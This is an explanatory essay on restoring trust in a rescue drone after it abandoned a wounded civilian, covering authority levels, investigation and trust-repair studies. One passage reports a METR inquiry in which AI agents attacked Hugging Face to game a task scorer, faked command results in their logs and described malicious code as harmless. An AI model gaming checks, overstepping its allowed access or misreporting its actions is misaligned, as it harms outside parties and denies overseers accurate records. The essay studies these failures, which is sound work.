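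A written plan also helps after the mission. Webb and Hunt propose comparing what happened with the plan to see whether the violation came from a technical fault, a team member acting outside their role or a flaw in the plan itself. They would also simulate other interventions to see whether one would have worked better. If the flood team's rules covered only the missing hikers, a flaw in its plan contributed to the violation.

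### Four steps of authority

For a rescue team, a scale of four steps is easier to use than Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

| Step | General rule | When the drone detects a wounded stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports only | The drone sends information and the operator decides | It sends the position and a picture, then circles until the operator instructs it |
| 2. Proposes and waits | The drone recommends an action and needs approval | It also recommends staying or leaving, then circles until the operator approves |
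| 3. Acts unless vetoed | The drone announces an action and carries it out if nobody objects in time | It announces that it will leave in 60 seconds, and leaves if nobody objects |
| 4. Acts and reports | The drone decides and immediately informs the operator | It stays or leaves by its own ranking of goals and sends the position at once |

During the flood, the drone acted without reporting, so it had more authority than even the fourth step allows. It could therefore have had a great deal of autonomy and still sent the quick message that would have helped the civilian most.

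The largest change comes between the second and third steps. At the second, the drone stays with the casualty if the operator does not answer, but at the third it can leave after 60 seconds without an answer. In a valley with poor reception, the operator may not receive the message in time to veto the decision, which in practice leaves the drone deciding alone. The team could prevent this by starting the 60 seconds only when the operator's handset confirms that the message has arrived.

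On the morning after the flood, the operator would put the decision to leave a wounded person at the first step. The drone could still record what it would have done, so the team could compare its choices with the operator's. Once the developer had changed the software and the team had replayed the original footage through it, the drone could start making recommendations. If these were sound, the team could let it act unless vetoed, and later let it act and report. If it recommended leaving someone for a poor reason, the team would move it back down. It is hard to say how many sound decisions the drone should have to make before each step up.

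The operator may not feel comfortable with each step right away. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that trust in AI teammates tends to drop quickly and recover slowly, and they recommended making a machine's reasoning and corrective actions visible when trust is under threat. A record showing each recommendation beside the operator's decision would make some of this visible, and would help a new operator who was not there during the flood.

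### Restricting one decision or all of them

A team can put the drone's decisions at different steps. It could leave route, altitude and battery changes at the fourth step and move only the decision to leave a wounded person to the first. The flight log supports this narrow restriction, since the camera, detection software and navigation all worked.

People may already make this distinction. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports focus groups with people who had just completed a task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations. Participants thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, but still felt able to trust it to perform tasks. Taking such a machine out of service entirely would waste abilities that its teammates still trust.

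The argument for a broader restriction is that a moral fault may affect more than one decision. Gillespie and Dietz noted that people tend to expect a failure of integrity to recur in other circumstances. Whether a machine's failure will recur depends on its software. If the drone left the civilian because of a special rule about people outside the search party, changing that rule may be enough. If it did so because its software favors saving time in general, the same preference might determine how low the drone flies over a crowd or which of two casualties it reports first.

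The restriction should therefore cover every decision that depends on the suspect priority. The team won't know at first which decisions those are, so it makes sense to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as the investigation proceeds. For a day, the flood drone might need permission for any action that affects people on the ground, but still manage its own battery.

The team must also decide what to do about its other drones. One unreliable machine can make people lose trust in the whole group, which researchers call the "pull-down effect". PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024) covers research in which experienced fighter pilots told reliable drones from unreliable ones, so the effect is not inevitable. But that research was about reliability. A cracked lens on one drone is no reason to doubt the others, but drones with the same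 software have the same priorities. After an ethical violation that stems from shared software, the team should restrict every drone that runs it, including those with clean records.

### What restriction costs, and how a team can reduce the cost

Someone else has to make every decision that the drone is no longer allowed to make. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses drones that would fly alongside crewed fighter aircraft, and cites an analyst's doubt that pilots in combat would have time to manage them. In a rescue, if the drone detects 40 people in a day and each request takes the operator two minutes, the requests take 80 minutes. If the rule covers only people who appear to be wounded, and there are four, the requests take eight minutes. A narrow restriction therefore takes less of the operator's time and better reflects what the drone can do.

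Delay can do more harm than the extra work. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* considers systems that monitor a pilot's condition and could intervene in an emergency. A system that always needed lengthy confirmation before acting would be of little use to a pilot rapidly losing the ability to fly. The search drone can avoid part of this problem because it needs permission only to leave, so it can send the position and circle on its own. The hikers still lose the minutes it spends circling, but a person has now seen both needs and can decide between them.

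People can also start to approve requests out of habit. *Loyal Wingmen* gives the example of a drone that rapidly offers a pilot a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft mislabelled as a threat. In the rush, the pilot may miss the mistake. A search drone operator who has approved 30 sensible requests to fly on may approve the next without looking at the picture.

Experiments suggest that people defer to a machine even when its advice is worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified simulated targets as enemies or civilian allies and then received a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20% in both experiments. Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their minds about people they had identified as civilian allies than about those they had identified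 as enemies. But asking operators to decide before they see the machine's advice would not be a complete safeguard, because the participants had done so and still deferred to the robot.

It may be safer for the drone to withhold its recommendation. At the first step, it sends only a picture, a position and an estimate of the delay, so the operator has no advice to defer to. This is a reason to keep a serious decision at that step for longer than the drone's record alone would suggest. When the drone begins to make recommendations, the team could include some deliberately bad ones in training to see whether the operator catches them.

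Teams may also let a restriction lapse without deciding to. The developers of the battlefield triage drone list "automation creep" among its risks, along with medics relying on the system too much or too little. A tool that began as an adviser can end up making the decisions if busy people stop questioning it. Recording how often the operator disagrees with the drone, and how long each decision takes, would help reveal this. If the operator starts approving within a second, the drone is in effect back at the fourth step.

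The timing of a restriction matters as well. According to the framework for fighter aviation, a system that abruptly takes control from a pilot may surprise the pilot and make them less willing to rely on it later. An abrupt transfer from machine to human could be just as awkward. If the operator had discovered the drone's choice at noon, with the hikers still missing, taking over all its functions would have meant flying it by hand while directing the ground crew. The crew might also have been counting on the drone to cover its side of the valley alone.

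The framework establishes authority through rules for particular scenarios and through training. The search team would practise a restricted mode in advance, so that the operator could switch it on with one command and everyone would know what would change. At noon, the operator could require the drone to ask before leaving any wounded person, while letting it continue its search, and send someone back for the civilian. Broader restrictions could wait until the drone had landed, unless it was about to endanger someone else.

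## The view that the violation is a fault to investigate, for which people answer

Restricting the drone may stop it from leaving another casualty behind, but it does not explain why the drone left the first one. Some people think finding out why matters more than an apology or a period of good conduct. In their view, the drone has no character to redeem, and it flew past the civilian because of how people designed it, the data they trained it on, the instructions they gave it and their decision to use it in a flooded valley. They think the team should treat the act as the result of a fault, find and correct that fault, and expect people to answer for the harm.

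### Why people answer for a machine

Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) make a version of this argument in *Responsible (use of) AI*, mainly about military systems. They warn that calling a machine ethical encourages people to expect moral judgment from something that may have none. They would place responsibility for ethical conduct more on the combined system of people and machine and less on the machine itself.

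Lyons and colleagues borrow Virginia Dignum's three levels of moral behaviour in machines. At the lowest level, a machine has no social awareness and inherits its makers' values. At the middle level, it follows rules about morally relevant features of a situation and can adapt to human norms. At the highest level, it reflects on its own conduct. Lyons and colleagues considered the upper two levels technically immature in 2023, so their argument concerns the lowest.

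One of their examples resembles the flood rescue. A rescue robot identifies a victim and communicates an interest in helping, then passes by because it is following a programmed route and has no authority to leave it. They expect the victim to react badly. An apology from the robot would be misplaced, since people chose the route and withheld the authority.

A person can understand a criticism, dispute it and change because of it, but scolding an ordinary search drone does not alter its software. This difference weakens the objection that people are also products of their upbringing and their orders, and we still blame them. The objection would be stronger for a machine that could respond to blame as a person can.

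Aviation already has a rule that separates authority from responsibility. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, explained that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under US rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight however much automation is used, even if the pilot is on the ground.

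On this principle, giving the drone less authority changes who decides about the wounded, but people were already responsible for those decisions. Nobody at the rescue service could defend themselves by pointing out that the drone had made the choice.

A person can be answerable for an outcome without being at fault for it. The head of the rescue service may owe the civilian an explanation, an apology and medical costs even if no employee was careless. That apology would also avoid the problem with scripted regret, because the head of the service can actually be sorry.

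The pilots who saw themselves as parents to a machine teammate expected to feel personally responsible for it. Lyons and colleagues, drawing on Luke Munn's critique of AI ethics, extend accountability to designers, testers and the leaders of organisations that sell or use the technology. They add that outside regulators may have to enforce this accountability.

If this view is right, the operator's trust in the drone depends largely on trust in those people. The operator needs to know whether they found the right fault and whether their tests would reveal another one.

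### From the flight log to a tested correction

The investigators should first copy everything that could explain the act, including the flight log, camera footage, software version, settings, mission order and radio messages. They should do this before anyone updates the drone, because an update could overwrite the settings that led it to fly on. They should keep the copies where neither the drone nor anyone under investigation can change them.

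Next, they should reconstruct what the drone sensed and what people had told it at the time, including the software's confidence that the person was wounded, the remaining battery charge, and the order in force. They should separate this from what people learned later. The ground crew now knows that the civilian lay there for hours, but the drone had only an estimate of when help might arrive.

They can then replay the case by running the same software on the same inputs. If the software does not make the same choice, the reconstruction is missing something, or the software has a random element and they need to run it many times. Once they can reproduce the choice, they should change one factor at a time.

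Suppose the drone stops for a casualty only if the value of stopping exceeds the penalty for the delay. Circling takes six minutes. The penalty is 10 points a minute under an order to find the hikers "as quickly as possible" and 5 points a minute under a routine order. Stopping is worth 100 points for a missing hiker and 40 for a stranger.

| Replay | Value of stopping | Cost of delay | What the drone does |
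|---|---|---|---|
| As flown | 40 | 60 | Flies on |
| Clearer picture of the civilian | 40 | 60 | Flies on |
| A missing hiker in the civilian's place | 100 | 60 | Stops |
| Routine order | 40 | 30 | Stops |
| New rule to ask before leaving any wounded person | 40 | 60 | Circles and asks |

A clearer picture would not have changed what the drone did, so poor detection was not the cause. Any of the other three changes would have kept the drone with the casualty, so investigators cannot identify a single true cause from the replay. They must judge which factor should have been different, which is partly a moral question. If the rescue service believes that a wounded stranger matters as much as a missing hiker, the 40 is wrong. If it accepts ranking the stranger lower but never meant an urgent order to make the drone abandon people, the fault lies in how the software handles urgency or how the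 planner expressed it.

Changing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose a low battery would have made the drone fly on anyway. Raising the value it assigns to a stranger would then leave its choice unchanged, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that the original value was harmless. When no single change makes a difference, they should change two factors together.

If the drone turns aside in the replay, the recorded footage no longer shows what its camera would have seen, so the investigators need a simulation for the rest of the flight.

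### Four faults and their remedies

The log rules out a missed detection in the flood rescue. Fixing that fault would have required a better sensor or more training images of people lying partly under water. Lyons and colleagues also recommend model cards, short documents that describe what a model was trained on, how often it fails and where it may be unreliable. If the card warned about floodwater and a manager sent the drone without a human spotter, much of the responsibility would move from the developer to the manager.

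If the fault is a badly weighted objective, a better camera might help the drone recognise more people, but it would still fly past them. The developer has to change the weights, and the rescue service should decide what to change them to, because the weights express its priorities. A new weight can also cause problems. For example, if stopping for any injured stranger were worth 100 points, the drone might stay with someone who had a sprained ankle while the hikers drowned.

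The developer could instead leave the weights unchanged and limit what the drone can do. Lyons and colleagues describe run-time assurance, in which a separate component monitors a complex system's output and changes it when necessary. Their main example is a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings and pulls up. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

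A similar monitor on the drone could block any command to leave a wounded person until the operator replied. It would work whatever the weights were, but not if the camera missed the person. Lyons and colleagues warn that moral principles are hard to encode precisely and suggest using such monitors to assure safety in narrow applications, and a rule about leaving detected casualties is narrow enough for that.

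An ambiguous order calls for a different correction. The planner who wrote "as quickly as possible" may have meant that the drone should not waste time, and assumed that anyone would stop for a wounded person. Human searchers would probably have assumed the same. The planner should write clearer orders, but the designer should also make the drone display how it has interpreted an order before take-off, for example that it will not stop for anyone outside the search party. Otherwise the next planner could easily make the same mistake.

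The drone may also have lacked a rule for reporting casualties who were not on its list. The weights explain why it flew on, but not why it failed to send the civilian's position, since sending it would hardly have affected the hikers. If the rule was missing, the flood rescue involved two faults, and correcting the weights would fix only one. The service would have to write the rule and the developer would have to build it in. Whoever approved the drone for searches without such a rule should answer for the omission.

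Replaying the original footage after the correction is a necessary but weak test. The software might now stop for that civilian in that light and still fly past a child under a tree. The team should test it on cases it has not encountered, with different injuries, weather and orders, and with two casualties at once. The tests should also include people who need no help, so that a drone that stops for everyone fails. Someone other than the developer should choose these cases and keep them secret until the test.

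Lyons and colleagues recommend creating morally contentious situations and gradually making them harder while people watch. This gives the operator a chance to learn how the drone behaves, which a certificate from the developer would not provide.

### How far to believe a machine's own account

The investigation is easiest when the drone's priorities are a short list of numbers. If a large neural network makes the choice, even its developer may be unable to tell which of its millions of settings mattered. If the drone used a language model to plan its route, investigators could ask it for an explanation and get a fluent one within seconds, but that explanation might not match the process that led to the act.

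Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer or action. An explanation can raise an operator's trust whether or not it is faithful, so the team should treat it as a hypothesis. If the drone reports that it flew on because its battery was low, the investigators can replay the case with a full battery. If the drone still flies on, its decision did not depend on the low battery.

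There is good reason to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. A system that deceives people to finish a task may also give a misleading account of how it did so, though the report's findings are not a direct measure of faithfulness.

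A month later, in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry. The agents were not working as members of a human team, but the investigators still had to find out what they had done and why.

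Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their chains of thought (the text a model generates as it works through a task). The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

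OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, apart from redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They therefore could not replay that model's decisions with one factor changed, and relied heavily on what the agents had written.

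They concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their tasks, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' work. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate.

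The agents also believed that the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator could learn of this mistaken belief only from the agents' own writing, so their accounts were useful. But an agent's stated motive does not fully explain its conduct. The impossible tasks help to explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why their training had left them willing to attack an outside company.

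The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the inquiry did not examine whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

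Even the findings within the inquiry's scope were uncertain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave malicious code a harmless description. METR found no specific case of an analyst lying but could not rule it out.

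The records were imperfect too. In at least 96 of them, agents had made a command's result look different from what really happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A search team should therefore check a drone's log against evidence from outside the drone, such as radar tracks and the radio messages the crew received.

The inquiry began with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators later received a much broader set, they substantially revised their report. A rescue team that examined only the few minutes around the incident with the civilian could make a similar mistake, because the same drone may have flown past other people on earlier searches without anyone noticing.

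A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the inquiry, criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Independence also matters in the drone case, because the developer may be the only party able to interpret the log and would benefit if the investigation blamed the operator.

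The incident complicates the claim that machines have no moral awareness. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

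A person who reasoned like this would deserve blame. Defenders of human responsibility can reply that training produced both the ability to state the norm and the tendency to override it, so the developer should answer for the gap. This seems right, but the idea that a machine merely inherits its makers' values fits these agents less well than it fits a search drone. Because a machine can state a norm and still override it, an operator should also give little weight to a drone's correct statement of the rule about casualties.

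### When blame falls on the nearest operator

If people must answer for what machines do, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

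The operator in the flood rescue is easy to blame because their name is on the mission record and they sent the drone out. But they received no alert about the civilian and learned what had happened from the log that evening.

Pritchett's talk supports this objection as much as it supports holding people responsible. She described the split between authority and responsibility as a flaw in how aviation uses automation. Pilots must supervise increasingly complex systems, notice subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and most autonomous systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits and alert a person.

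She also objected to the idea that pilot error justifies more automation. Pilots are involved in every accident because they are on the aircraft trying to fix the problem. Technical malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with them quietly. The same bias could affect an inquiry into the drone. An operator may have corrected its route ten times that week without anyone recording it, while the one failure they could not prevent was documented.

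Cutting the drone's authority can make this worse, even if it makes the civilian safer, because it may become easier to blame the operator. If the operator has to approve every decision to leave a casualty, they become the person who made each choice, including any they approved in seconds based on a poor picture.

The best reply is that responsibility should depend on what each person controlled and knew. Investigators should ask what each person decided, what they could have known, and whether they had the time and means to prevent the harm. The developer may have chosen the low value for strangers, a manager may have approved the drone without a reporting rule, and the planner may have written the unclear order. The operator had no warning and no chance to intervene, so they bear little of the fault. If the drone had sent an alert and the operator had ignored it, they would bear more of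 it.

Dividing responsibility this way also lets the developer, the manager and the planner each blame the other two. The rescue service can prevent this by naming in advance one senior person who will answer to anyone the drone harms, whoever is at fault. The civilian would then get an explanation and help without waiting for the investigation to assign blame.

A service that holds operators responsible for a drone must also give them real control over it. They need to be able to override it and to receive its alerts in time to act. They should also be free to refuse to fly it until they have seen the new test results.

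## Whether an unethical act damages trust differently from an error

An investigation can establish whether the drone failed to see the civilian or saw them and flew on. Whether that difference affects the operator's trust is a separate question, and much of the advice on repair depends on the answer. Most experiments on repairing trust in machines have used errors, such as a missed enemy or a wrong box. A rescue service can borrow the remedies that worked in those experiments if an unethical act damages trust in the same way. Otherwise, most of the experiments are of little direct use to the service.

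An unethical act could damage trust differently from an error in several ways. It might lower trust further than an error that did equal harm, in which case the usual remedies might still work, but more trust would need to be restored. It might damage a different part of trust, so that the operator doubts the drone's priorities but not its camera. Or trust might fall equally after both but recover only after the error. This difference in recovery would be the strongest reason not to rely on remedies tested on errors.

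### Teammates that kept misbehaving

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, tested whether an apology or a denial could repair trust after an ethical violation. Forty teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, completed three missions in a simulated environment. During each mission the autonomous teammate acted ethically or unethically, then apologised or issued a denial. The researchers measured trust in the team, in the autonomous teammate and in the other human, along with the team's performance.

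People whose teammate acted unethically trusted it significantly less and also trusted the team as a whole less. They rated the teammate much more unethical, so they had noticed what it did. Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust. The team's score did not depend on whether the teammate behaved ethically, and teams with an unethical teammate finished sooner.

The flood rescue was similar, since a manager could not have told from the search results that the crew no longer wanted to depend on the drone.

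This experiment compared unethical conduct with ethical conduct, not with error. It is good evidence that ethical violations harm trust, but it doesn't show whether an error of the same size would have done less harm.

The experiment was also a hard test for an apology. The unethical teammate offended again on the next mission, so by the end of the third, participants had seen it break the promise implied by its apology twice. A denial also becomes harder to believe with each violation. Apologies and denials would probably have failed to repair trust in these conditions even if the teammate had only been making errors, so the result does not show that an apology fails after a single violation followed by good conduct. The result is most relevant to a team that puts a drone back into service without correcting its software.

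Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, used a similar team of two participants and an AI teammate secretly played by a person working for the researchers. They measured signs of trust separately, including how closely participants monitored their teammates, how confident they felt and how afraid they were. Unethical acts affected nearly all of these measures, but by the third mission trust in the AI teammate had returned to its level in the first.

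This can still be consistent with the finding that trust was not restored, because the researchers measured trust after each mission. The first measurement therefore followed the first unethical act, and trust could return to that level yet remain lower than it would have been if the teammate had done nothing wrong.

Better behaviour can hardly explain the recovery either, since the unethical teammate was still misbehaving. Participants may have become used to the misbehaviour or learned what to expect. An operator who knows that a drone never stops for strangers can send a ground crew behind it and worry less, without thinking any better of the drone.

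Two results point to a difference from errors. Trust in the teammates was not significantly related to how well individuals performed, and the AI's ethics mostly did not affect trust in the other human. The researchers noted that both findings differed from earlier work on failures of competence. But that work used different tasks and participants, so the type of violation may not explain the difference.

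Claire Textor and colleagues reported two further studies in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. In one, participants read scenarios in which an autonomous teammate recommended actions that followed or broke a set of ethical principles. Violations made participants trust the teammate less and see it as less ethical. The kind of principle the teammate broke affected how unethical it seemed, but not how much participants trusted it.

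The loss of trust therefore did not simply match moral disapproval. An operator might think abandoning a casualty is far worse than filming people in their homes, yet be about equally unwilling to depend on a drone that had done either. If so, a team can't estimate the loss of trust by asking how wrong the act was.

In the other study, focus group members still felt able to trust an unethical teammate with tasks. The teammate had apologised or denied wrongdoing, but neither response repaired the damage. The members' answers suggest that people keep some trust in a machine's competence after an ethical violation. But focus groups cannot measure how much trust remained, and members may agree with whoever speaks first.

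### Equal losses with different motives

To compare an ethical violation with an error, researchers need two acts that do the same harm. Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, describe a game their laboratory had introduced the year before. A player and a robot search for hidden targets over ten rounds, and each target changes the team's score, the finder's own score or both.

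| Target | Team score | Finder's own score | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | Good conduct |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | Performance failure |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | Moral violation |

After each round, players decide whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, before they learn what the robot collected. The choice depends on what they expect from the robot, so it measures reliance, which most of the other studies do not. Players also complete a questionnaire that measures performance trust and moral trust separately.

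A player who cared only about the team's points would treat a robot that collects red circles the same as one that collects pink triangles. About 100 people played the game online, and preliminary results indicated that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust and that people reacted differently to the two kinds of failure. Trivedi and colleagues gave no figures for the size of the difference, so this is only a promising lead.

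The two acts differed in more than their ethics. The robot that took a pink triangle ended the round 100 points better off, so players may have resented losing to it as well as disapproved of what it did. The robot's motive is also strange, because an ordinary search drone has no use for points of its own, and the flood drone gained nothing by leaving the civilian. The laboratory planned a more realistic version set in an office, with fires and fire extinguishers as targets, but the moral violation is still the robot taking something for itself, in this case a life potion.

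Several experiments found that unethical acts and errors damage different parts of trust. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people searched for gold coins with a robot. Competence failures did more damage to performance trust, while integrity failures did more damage to moral trust and were more serious overall. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf) found a similar division in a laboratory study.

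In Nagy's experiment, participants played an online search game with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust through either incompetence or a lack of integrity. Integrity violations damaged moral trust more than incompetence did and made people less willing to work with the robot again. To Nagy's surprise, the two kinds of violation did not differ in their effect on performance trust.

One explanation is that a moral violation also makes people doubt a machine's competence. Another is that a robot that takes points for itself is a worse search partner, so players were right to rate its performance lower. The flood drone performed its assigned task well, so its reputation for competence might suffer less than these games suggest.

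Nagy's robot also responded to each violation with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, concludes that compensation worked best, raising trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort. This is some evidence that trust can be repaired after a machine does wrong. However, the hours the civilian spent waiting can't be returned, unlike what a robot takes in a game.

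The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems because several use versions of the same kind of search game, and De Graaf both supervised Nagy's thesis and co-wrote the laboratory study. Researchers using other tasks and other kinds of violation would need to find the same pattern before a rescue service could rely on it.

### An explosion explained as a mistake or a choice

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) avoided portraying a robot as selfish. They argued that a machine is more likely to harm someone through a trade-off, because its designers prioritized one goal over another.

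In one experiment, 44 students, mostly Dutch, scouted for enemy troops in a computer game. Half followed a virtual soldier and half followed a four-legged virtual robot. Each partner was supposed to detect explosives. An experimenter in the next room controlled the partner. Participants with the soldier had met this person, while those with the robot believed it was acting autonomously.

The partner first led the participant safely past an explosive. Later, another exploded a few metres ahead, startling the participant but doing no harm. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak. In the choice version, it said it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time. In both, it acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. Each participant completed two missions and heard a different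 explanation in each.

Participants rated the partner's trustworthiness three times in each mission, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for soldiers and robots together.

| Quality and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
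| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The ratings just after the explosion are almost identical because participants did not yet know its cause, so these ratings cannot show whether a choice does more immediate damage than an error. The ratings diverged only after the explanation. Ability recovered partly in both cases. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels when participants learned of an error, but when they learned of a choice, integrity barely moved and benevolence fell further.

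Kox and colleagues treated both explanations as attempts at repair. But the explanation of the choice was also the first sign that the partner had knowingly accepted a risk to the participant, so the further fall in benevolence is probably the closest thing in this experiment to a measure of the damage done by a deliberate act.

The wording may account for part of the difference. The error explanation included "I failed to advise you correctly", which the researchers thought might have made it an apology. In the choice explanation, the partner defended its decision and admitted no fault. Separating the effect of the cause from that of the admission would require another experiment in which the partner admits it chose wrongly.

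Timing may matter too. The partner revealed its priorities only halfway through the mission, and Kox and colleagues suspected that this lack of openness helped keep its perceived integrity low. They expected a less negative reaction from people who knew the priorities from the start. The flood crew learned even later, from a log that evening, so they might object to the secrecy as well as to the choice.

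*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* offers a more hopeful view of explanations. Because norms conflict, a robot that follows one must sometimes break another and face someone's disapproval. The paper presents justification as a powerful way to manage that disapproval. The choice explanation in the explosion experiment was a justification of sorts, but "we were losing time" is a weak reason for risking someone's life, and a better one might have done more to restore trust.

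The error results fit better with other research. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had participants build structures from blocks with either a person or a physically present robot. The teammate made a mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to do better. Trust in the robot returned to its initial level. Trust in the human started higher, but fell more sharply after the mistake and did not fully recover. Trust in a robot can therefore recover fully after an error, at least in a low-stakes task.

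Studies disagree about whether people judge machines and humans differently. Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, compared people's reactions to human and robot partners. According to Kox and colleagues, participants judged robots more harshly for a lack of ability and humans more harshly for a lack of integrity or benevolence. Kox and colleagues also cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

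In the explosion experiment, the soldier and the robot received almost the same ratings throughout, and participants seemed to judge both by intention. The researchers suggested that the two may have felt too similar, since both were game characters that participants could not talk to. If the flood crew instead judged the drone by the outcome, they might forgive it because all the hikers survived.

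The two scenarios also put different people at risk. The explosion endangered the participant, who had good reason to doubt that the partner cared about them. The drone endangered a stranger, which might damage trust in its integrity more than trust in its benevolence.

### Whether one act can reveal bad priorities

The usual explanation for a difference between errors and violations is that people judge ability by average performance and integrity by the worst act they know of. Nagy cites this argument, which Kim and colleagues used to explain why an apology for cheating backfires. The invented probabilities below illustrate how a single act can count for much more when people judge integrity than when they judge ability.

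| What the drone does | Chance if it is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Effect on the odds that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a casualty | 5% | 25% | Multiplied by 5 |
| Detects a casualty | 95% | 75% | Multiplied by 0.79 |
| Leaves a wounded person | 0.1% | 10% | Multiplied by 100 |
| Stops for a wounded person | 99.9% | 90% | Multiplied by 0.90 |

In the top two rows, "sound" means the drone has a good camera, and in the bottom two it means the drone has acceptable priorities. Even a good camera sometimes misses people, so one miss is only moderately strong evidence of a bad camera, and each later detection offsets a fair amount of that evidence. A drone with acceptable priorities hardly ever leaves a wounded person, so leaving one even once is very strong evidence of bad priorities. Stopping for a wounded person later offsets little of that evidence, because a drone with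 bad priorities would usually stop too.

This reasoning depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. Suppose a drone with acceptable priorities would leave a wounded person 5% of the time because someone else was in greater danger. A drone with bad priorities would then be only twice as likely to leave, and the act would be weaker evidence than a missed casualty. People should therefore draw a much firmer conclusion from an act with no good explanation than from a hard trade-off.

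The contrast between errors and ethical violations is also less justified for machines than for people. A competent person can make an isolated mistake, but a camera that misses someone lying in brown floodwater will tend to miss the next person lying there too. A single error can therefore reveal a lasting defect in a machine, just as a single violation can.

The experimental evidence only partly fits the theory. The theory correctly predicts that people will hold an integrity violation against a robot more than a competence violation of similar size, as Nagy found for moral trust. It also fits the explosion experiment, in which perceived integrity recovered after an error but not after a choice.

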